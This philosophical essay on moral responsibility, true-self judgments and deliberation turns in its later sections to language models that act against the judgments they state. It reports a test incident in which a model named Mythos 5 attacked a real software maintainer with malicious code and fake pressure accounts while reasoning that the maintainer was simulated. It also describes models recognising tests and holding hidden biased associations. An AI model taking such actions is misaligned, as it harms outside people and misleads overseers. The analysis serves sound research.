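Acting quickly made a bad act look worse in the wallet experiment, but acting impulsively made one look better here, probably because the two experiments describe different kinds of impulsiveness. In *When Does a Defendant's Impulsivity Exculpate vs. Incriminate?*, an article for trial lawyers, Critcher and Inbar (2013) distinguish acting in the grip of emotion from acting rashly, which means settling on a course of action extremely fast. Observers can blame Jack's rage rather than his judgment, but Justin's speed gives them no such alternative, and participants thought he was calmer than Nate.

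Observers give a rescuer full credit whether she dived in because she was sure or because sympathy overwhelmed her. They count her speed in her favour in the first case and don't hold being overwhelmed against her in the second. But why should overwhelming sympathy express a person's own values any more than overwhelming anger does?

Pizarro and colleagues explain this with Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires. They think observers assume that people welcome their good impulses and would rather be without their bad ones. In a second experiment, participants praised a person less when told that he wished he did not have the kind impulse he acted on. In a third, participants rated how much each person wanted to have his impulse. On a nine-point scale, the average was 6.8 for good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones. This fits the theory only in part, because 4.8 is close to the middle of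 the scale, and participants apparently weren't convinced that the angry man rejected his anger.

When observers praise a quick act in full, their praise may also have less to do with the agent's mind than it seems. Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020) propose that blame serves mainly to punish and to signal the blamer's own character, while praise serves mainly to build relationships. Someone who wants Jack as a friend has little reason to work out how much control he had when he gave away his jacket.

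### The good true self

A different explanation is that people expect everyone to have something good deep inside. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad, and that observers' own values influenced what they counted as part of that self.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, for example from neglecting their children to caring for them, or the reverse. They rated how true each person was now being to the deepest part of himself. Changes for the better averaged 6.8 on a nine-point scale and changes for the worse 5.2. The second study used political changes, such as becoming religious or coming to support the environment.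 Liberals rated changes in a liberal direction 6.1 on average and changes in a conservative direction 4.9. Conservatives rated the liberal changes 5.6 and the conservative ones 6.6.

The tendency is far from absolute. When participants had to choose, they still attributed slightly more than half of the changes for the worse to the true self. But the tendency seems widespread. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports it in different cultures and even in people with a low opinion of humanity.

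The original third study comes closest to Huckleberry Finn's situation, because it sets a person's feelings against his beliefs. In one version, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In another, he is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Neither liberals nor conservatives consistently sided with feeling or with belief. According to Faraci and Shoemaker's *Good Selves, True Selves*, 57% of liberals thought that only Mark's feelings expressed his true self when he was attracted to men, and 38% thought so when his feelings were negative. Among conservatives, the figures were 26% and 68%.

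Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, asked 54 students directly about values. The students read about a man whose feelings sometimes lead him to act against his considered beliefs, and who wishes they didn't. In one version he believes in racial equality but feels a pull towards discrimination. In the other, loosely based on Huck, he believes in discrimination but feels a pull towards equality. Students were much more willing to say that the second man "actually values" equality than that the first "actually values" discrimination. Their judgments of how strongly his feelings or his beliefs drew him did not differ between the versions, but their judgments about his true self did, and this accounted statistically for much of the difference in what they thought he valued.

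The same researchers repeated the experiment on blame and praise with 327 adults and found a weaker pattern (p = 0.08). Ratings of the person's true self helped explain the pattern, but ratings of whether he wanted his impulse did not, which counts against the explanation based on second-order desires.

Statistics of this kind can't show which judgment comes first. Students who read about John, the biased manager, seemed to adjust their view of his true self to match how responsible they thought he was. Newman and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, telling 570 people at the start that a man was fundamentally good or evil. This influenced their later judgments overall, but it changed what they thought he valued by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Beliefs about the true self may therefore cause some of these judgments, but the evidence is weakest for judgments about what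 a person values, which matter most here.

### How much such intuitions prove

Many readers feel that Huck's lie shows who he really is, and philosophers have used that reaction against theories that identify the self with considered judgment. But nearly all of today's readers think the lie was right and, if the experiments are a guide, would therefore tend to see the real Huck in it whatever role it played in his psychology. A reader in 1850 who approved of slavery might have felt just as strongly that the real Huck was the boy who resolved to turn Jim in.

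A reader's intuition that a good act shows the real person is weak evidence if readers would probably have it either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers say a good act shows the real person in 80% of the cases where it does and 70% of the cases where it doesn't. If we started at even odds that Huck's act shows the real Huck, hearing a reader say so should raise our estimate only to 53%.

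This problem extends beyond Huck. Endorsement theorists rely on our sense that the unwilling addict's craving is alien to him, but most of us also think it would be better for him not to take the drug. We might be less inclined to see a miser's recurrent urge to give money away as alien, even if he hates it. If so, our intuition about the addict rests partly on our disapproval of the drug, and Frankfurt's example is weaker evidence for his theory than it appears.

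Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people simply assume everyone is good deep down. They asked participants about a white racist named Tom, who believes he has a duty to humiliate people of other races. In one pair of stories, he spits on a black man who has fallen over. On a seven-point scale, participants rated his blame at 6.7 if he had chosen racism despite a decent upbringing, and at 5.4 if he had learned it as a child on an isolated island. If people generally saw bad acts as foreign to a person's true self, they should have been more lenient towards the Tom who chose racism.

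In the other pair of stories, Tom goes against his beliefs and helps the man up. Participants rated him 5.4 for praise if he had grown up with racism and 4.3 if he had chosen it, though a later study found a smaller gap. Faraci and Shoemaker propose that observers give people the benefit of the doubt when something outside the person, such as his childhood or a surge of emotion, readily explains bad conduct. They add that participants can do this easily because they have not been spat on themselves.

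Their proposal makes observers look more reasonable, because a racist upbringing is relevant to what someone's act expresses. It helps less with Mark. They say conservatives see his attraction to men as an unruly emotion that has taken hold of him, while liberals see his belief that it is wrong as something he picked up as a child. So observers' values still influence what they see as coming from outside him.

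A better defence is that people can be right about what responsibility depends on but poor at detecting it. Across these studies, people praise and blame someone more when they think an act expresses his true self, as deep-self theories say they should. A theorist can test whether it does with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. An abolitionist and a slaveholder could agree that Huck apologised to Jim, felt sick at the thought of betraying him, and would be miserable if the hunters caught Jim. They would disagree only about whether this was to Huck's credit. Arpaly's case for the depth of Huck's concern relies mostly on such evidence, so it still holds, though readers' feeling that they have seen the real Huck gives it little support.

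How much praise someone deserves, unlike what they value, depends partly on whether the act was right. On Arpaly's account, people deserve praise for responding to the reasons that make an act right, so a judge has to know what those reasons are. An observer can therefore let his moral views influence how much he praises Huck, provided the views are correct, but he would be mistaken to let them settle what Huck values.

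### One thought too many

Observers who prefer a quick rescue to a slow one may have a better reason than a belief in hidden goodness. In 1976, Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Suppose he saves her because he thinks that she is his wife and that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations. Williams said this gives him "one thought too many", as his wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough.

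Frankfurt later went further and suggested that the man should have no thoughts at all. If he loves her, he sees her in the water and jumps in. This suggestion is surprising from an endorsement theorist, though it fits Frankfurt's later view of love.

The extra thought is worrying because it suggests that his love would not have moved him to act unless he believed the rescue was permissible. The philosopher Barbara Herman replied, on behalf of Kantian ethics, that a good person's love should be conditional in this way. He ought to hold back if he could reach his wife only by pushing a child underwater. But he can be disposed to hold back in that case without thinking about it during the rescue, just as Olivia would have kept her cookie if giving it away had hurt someone. So a man who jumps in without thinking may be as morally careful as one who first checks whether the rescue is permissible.

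Williams's point also applies only to deliberation about whether to help. If the man spends ten seconds looking for a rope, he is thinking about how to help, because he cares. In some roles, a person should also consider whether to help. In a 2000 study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital director who had to choose between paying for a sick child's transplant and buying equipment. People judged him more harshly the longer he took, whichever he chose, which suggests that they thought it wrong even to weigh a child's life against money. But to do his job well, a director has to weigh the cost of treating one patient against the needs of others.

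Critcher and colleagues repeated the study, keeping the same wording, with a director who lets the child die, and found the reverse. Participants were harsher when he found the decision easy (4.2 on a nine-point scale of punitiveness) than when he agonised over it (3.4). In a further version with two directors, participants thought slightly better of the one who saved the child quickly than of the one who did so slowly. Observers therefore seem to give a person slightly less credit for a good choice made after deliberation, and to judge a bad one somewhat more leniently. Both results fit Williams's example, in which the man makes the choice his wife wants but disappoints her by how he reached it.

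A woman whose rescuer paused at the water's edge would need to know what he was thinking about. If he paused because he can barely swim, she has no reason to think he loves her less. She has some reason to think so if he was working out whether he was allowed to save her.

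## Language models that act against the judgments they state

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write and, increasingly, to carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers can test it in ways they can't test the man at the water's edge. They can save its situation at one moment, run it from there as often as they like to see whether it acts the same way again, and stop it partway to question it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such systems, did this in 2026 after a model tried to attack a stranger's software project.

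Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran the project to accept it. While doing this, it described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

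### One situation, continued and questioned

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model attacked because it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one. They took a summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it a direct question about the maintainer. They simulated everything the model did from then on, so it could not hurt anyone.

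With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparing an attack as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5 judged the attack harmful while carrying it out. The model's answer and its attack were separate continuations of the same summary, and nobody questioned it in the continuation where it attacked. In this respect it is more like Randy, who would have remembered the bourbon if asked, than like Huck, who acted against his own judgment. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

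The researchers ran Mythos 5 at its highest reasoning setting, at which it writes out long workings before it acts, so its attacks were not automatic in the sense of being quick or thoughtless. But they found that it often argued badly. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17% of answers, it argued that no proper exercise would authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

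All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than Anthropic's less capable models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured reasoning toward whatever conclusion let the model finish its task, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained it.

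Other models also show the gap between answers and behaviour seen in Mythos 5, though its size depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

We can describe all this without deciding whether a language model has a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes describing a system "as if" it had goals or made inferences from the stronger claim that it really has intentions or understanding. In the as-if sense, a model's judgment is just the answer it tends to give when asked.

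### Passing one test of bias and failing another

Psychologists had already found a similar gap in tests of prejudice. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 standard tests of bias, and it showed little or none. When a question about people did not contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

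They then adapted the Implicit Association Test for eight models. A model receives a list of words and has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women, plus the share of Ben's that fit the stereotype of men, minus 1. If Julia and Ben each get seven words, and five of hers concern weddings while five of his concern the office, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. The score is 1 if every word is assigned according to the stereotype and 0 if the words are divided evenly. Overall, the models showed biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

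The models also made biased choices between people. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when it had to assign a married couple to lead two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, it tended to give the management workshop to the husband, Ben. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the research, reports that the association scores predicted such choices better than measures based on the models' internal representations of words did.

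That link between test and behaviour is closer than psychologists usually find in people, but the researchers had designed the choices to match the associations. The choices also gave the models little other information, so they show which way a model leans when it has no better reason to choose, but not whether it would pass over a woman with a stronger record. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The word test is "implicit" only in that it doesn't mention prejudice and, unlike the human version, it does not measure speed.

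Letting a model reason first sometimes reduces the bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered a Claude model's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. The score for OpenAI's models was 0.41 without reasoning and 0.13 with it, but these scores came from two different models. Scores for Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama hardly changed. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that often appear near negative ones, as "cause" does near "damage". Reasoning did not reduce those associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. In some models, it may instead prompt them to apply what they learned about prejudice during safety training.

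This is roughly what Levy would predict, since he thinks reflection lets an agent check one attitude against the others. But reflection can't be relied on to correct a first inclination, because it may mostly serve that inclination instead. Mythos 5's long reasoning gave it more opportunity to consider the maintainer, and it often used that reasoning to justify disregarding the maintainer.

### How stable are the preferences?

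Asking whether a model's behaviour matches its values makes sense only if its answers don't vary at random. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of possible states of the world. The choices, especially those of larger models, were consistent enough to fit a utility function, which gives each state a number that is higher for states the model tends to choose over others.

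Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. He tested every pair of 32 qualities, in both orders and in eight framings. In the basic framing, honesty won 84% of its comparisons on average and pride won 10%. The other framings varied whether the improvement had a downside, who would receive it, and who would choose it. Only 26 of 384 statistical comparisons showed a reliable change in a quality's score.

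Nearly half of the clear preferences of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, reversed when the two options swapped places. Yazan treats a reversed pair as a tie, which keeps the order of the options from biasing the ranking but also makes stability easier to achieve. A model that always picked the first option would give every quality a score of 50% in every framing, and so would look perfectly stable without preferring anything. The wide gap between honesty and pride shows that the four models do not choose by position alone. Still, a stable ranking can hide many answers that depend on the order of the options.

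In one framing, Yazan told the models that improving one of two qualities would reduce the other, which resembles Sripada's question of whether a person would take a pill to erase an attachment. No moral quality fell significantly in any model's ranking. In a person, reluctance to give up honesty would be some evidence of caring about it. But these models only had to answer a question, and Yazan notes other research in which models' reports about themselves did not match their behaviour. The attacks on the maintainer are also a good reason to treat such reports with caution.

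### What the gap reveals

A model's answers to direct questions may be of little use for predicting what it will do. With 16 clarifications, anyone who relied on Mythos 5's judgment of the attack would have expected it to stop. Its behaviour in other tasks is a better guide. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios where attacking an outsider was not part of the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, a later version. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, it usually mentioned practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Mythos 5.1 mostly mentioned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

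The scenarios are also evidence of a lasting disposition. Brownstein's argument about bias had to combine experiments on different people, but here a single model showed the same tendency repeatedly. Anthropic also found biased reasoning and recklessness in several separate incidents, and had reported milder forms before. But all this evidence comes from cybersecurity work, so Levy's objection that a reaction confined to one kind of situation is too narrow to be a character trait may also apply to Mythos 5.

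Low rates of attack are harder to interpret. The later Claude models may have behaved well because they recognised the test, since they often suggested that someone might be testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently when it took them to be real.

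Suppose Mythos 5 does have a lasting disposition to attack in such tasks. On Watson's test, the judgment it gives when someone asks calmly would count as its value, but it failed to act on that judgment in the replays, which is evidence against this. Smith would set aside its answers and consider its one-sided arguments, which suggest that it tends to treat the task as more significant than a stranger's interests.

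On Sripada's view, Mythos 5 may resemble the father who went dancing, in that it ranked finishing its task far above sparing outsiders. Evidence that the maintainer was a real person made no difference to whether the model continued, but an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Its behaviour seems to have depended more on what it was allowed to do than on whom it would hurt.

That is still only an ordering of choices. On Sripada's account, a care also involves emotions and a commitment to keep caring, and none of these experiments gives good evidence that a model has either. This matters for theories based on quality of will. A person who attacked the maintainer in this way would show indifference to someone he ought to respect. A lawnmower that runs over someone's foot also lacks regard for that person, but nobody resents it. We can blame an agent for indifference only if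 it is the kind of thing that could have cared, or at least could have recognised what others may demand of it.

### Whether a model's outputs are its own

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not responsible agents. In Keshet's view, responsible agents commit themselves to what they do, which requires having thoughts that mean something to them and being able to regard their actions as their own. We can learn the temperature from a thermometer, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks the apparent meaning of a model's output likewise depends on the people who interpret it.

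A language model produces text one small piece at a time by calculating a probability for every possible next piece. A sampling procedure then selects one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet points out that a random draw is not a choice. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. Keshet concludes that models don't own their outputs or produce them for reasons, and that responsibility remains with the people and institutions who design, deploy and use the models.

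Keshet is right that randomness doesn't turn an output into a choice. But we can't tell whether reasons guided a sentence by describing only the last step in producing it. A person's speech ends in muscle contractions, and no single contraction responds to reasons. As with the driver's steering, the answer depends largely on how much of the process we include. A model that abandons an attack when its reasoning turns to the harm, as some of the later ones did, seems to respond to something that is in fact a reason. Keshet replies that models don't recognise reasons as reasons. That may be true, but the condition is demanding. Arpaly's Huck doesn't meet it, since he responds to Jim's humanity without recognising it as a reason to lie for him.

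Functionalists object to Keshet's view more broadly. They hold that a state is a belief or a commitment because of its causal role (what causes it and what it causes), so a model has a commitment if one of its internal states has the right role, whatever the model is made of. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs as a person from the same inputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a good answer to someone who looks only at outward behaviour, but functionalists also care about a system's internal organisation.

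When a person judges that something would hurt a stranger, the judgment usually makes her hesitate, look for another way, or feel guilty if she goes ahead. Mythos 5's judgment led it to answer a question correctly but had no visible effect on whether it continued the attack. Functionalists would count this as at best a fragment of a moral judgment. They can therefore agree with Keshet about Mythos 5 in these replays and still hold that a model whose judgments reliably shaped its behaviour would more plausibly be committed to them.

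### Cheese, grapes and fixed aims

In the encyclopedia entry that explained Randy's lapse, Sripada suggested that to be responsible, an artificial agent might need long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness, and control over its own aims. Mythos 5 pursued its task persistently, but people had set the task for it. It could identify an attack as harmful, but this seldom affected what it did. We can't tell from the experiments whether it is conscious.

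Sripada's 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, is about control over aims. In reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent then learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Sripada imagines an agent that gets a reward for cheese and none for grapes. Suppose cheese is worth 10 and grapes 0, and the left path leads to cheese and the right to grapes. Once the agent has learned this, it values going left at 10 and right at 0, so it goes left. It might reach the grapes through ignorance or by accident, but it cannot knowingly and competently choose them.

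Now suppose the designers reward the agent for harming people instead of helping them. The agent cannot knowingly and competently do good. It also can't learn a better aim, because the reward function determines what counts as successful learning. Sripada concludes that such an agent is not truly responsible for the harm it does. His argument doesn't assume that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything, or that people must be responsible for their desires before they can be responsible for acting on them.

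He considers several ways the agent might escape. Giving it a much larger world to act in doesn't change its aim. Adding randomness only makes it less predictable. If a higher-order reward function lets it choose among lower ones, the designers have fixed the higher one. The designers might also give it the abstract aim of doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. But they could just as easily have told it to do whatever its selfish interests require. It might then reason its way to a sound moral principle that could not motivate it.

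The last suggestion compares the agent to someone who revises her opinions in light of evidence. She can start with strange opinions and still reach the truth, provided she hasn't ruled it out completely, so perhaps an agent's first aims don't matter much either. Sripada replies that this person's opinions correspond to the agent's estimates of what each action is worth, which change with experience. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge her opinions, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

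Sripada seems right that this agent cannot choose its most basic aim, but it is less clear that this removes responsibility. JoJo's cruelty shows what he stands for, although he did not choose his values. A devoted mother may be unable to hurt her child knowingly and competently, and we don't think less of her devotion for that. Sripada could reply that these examples establish only attributability, while he is asking whether praise, blame and punishment are appropriate.

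The argument also applies less directly to language models than to the agent that seeks cheese. Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, but the finished model need not use the reward function when it acts. It may have learned to pursue something its developers never meant to reward, much as a person can keep a habit after losing interest in the reward that formed it. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about Mythos 5, it learned to reason its way past objections because it was rewarded for finishing tasks. That would be a fault in what the model learned, and we could not infer its aims from the reward function alone, though the model did not choose those aims.

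Sripada says his conclusion also applies to people if they are reinforcement-learning agents. He calls this an open empirical question, though he has defended the idea elsewhere. Biology would supply the basic rewards, and experience would attach them to particular things. A boy who enjoys his father's company and displays of athletic skill might become devoted to the Detroit Lions football team. If people are such agents, nobody is truly responsible for anything. Even careful deliberation would not make them responsible, because it would serve aims they never set. The shove on the subway would still reveal something about the passenger that a stumble would not.
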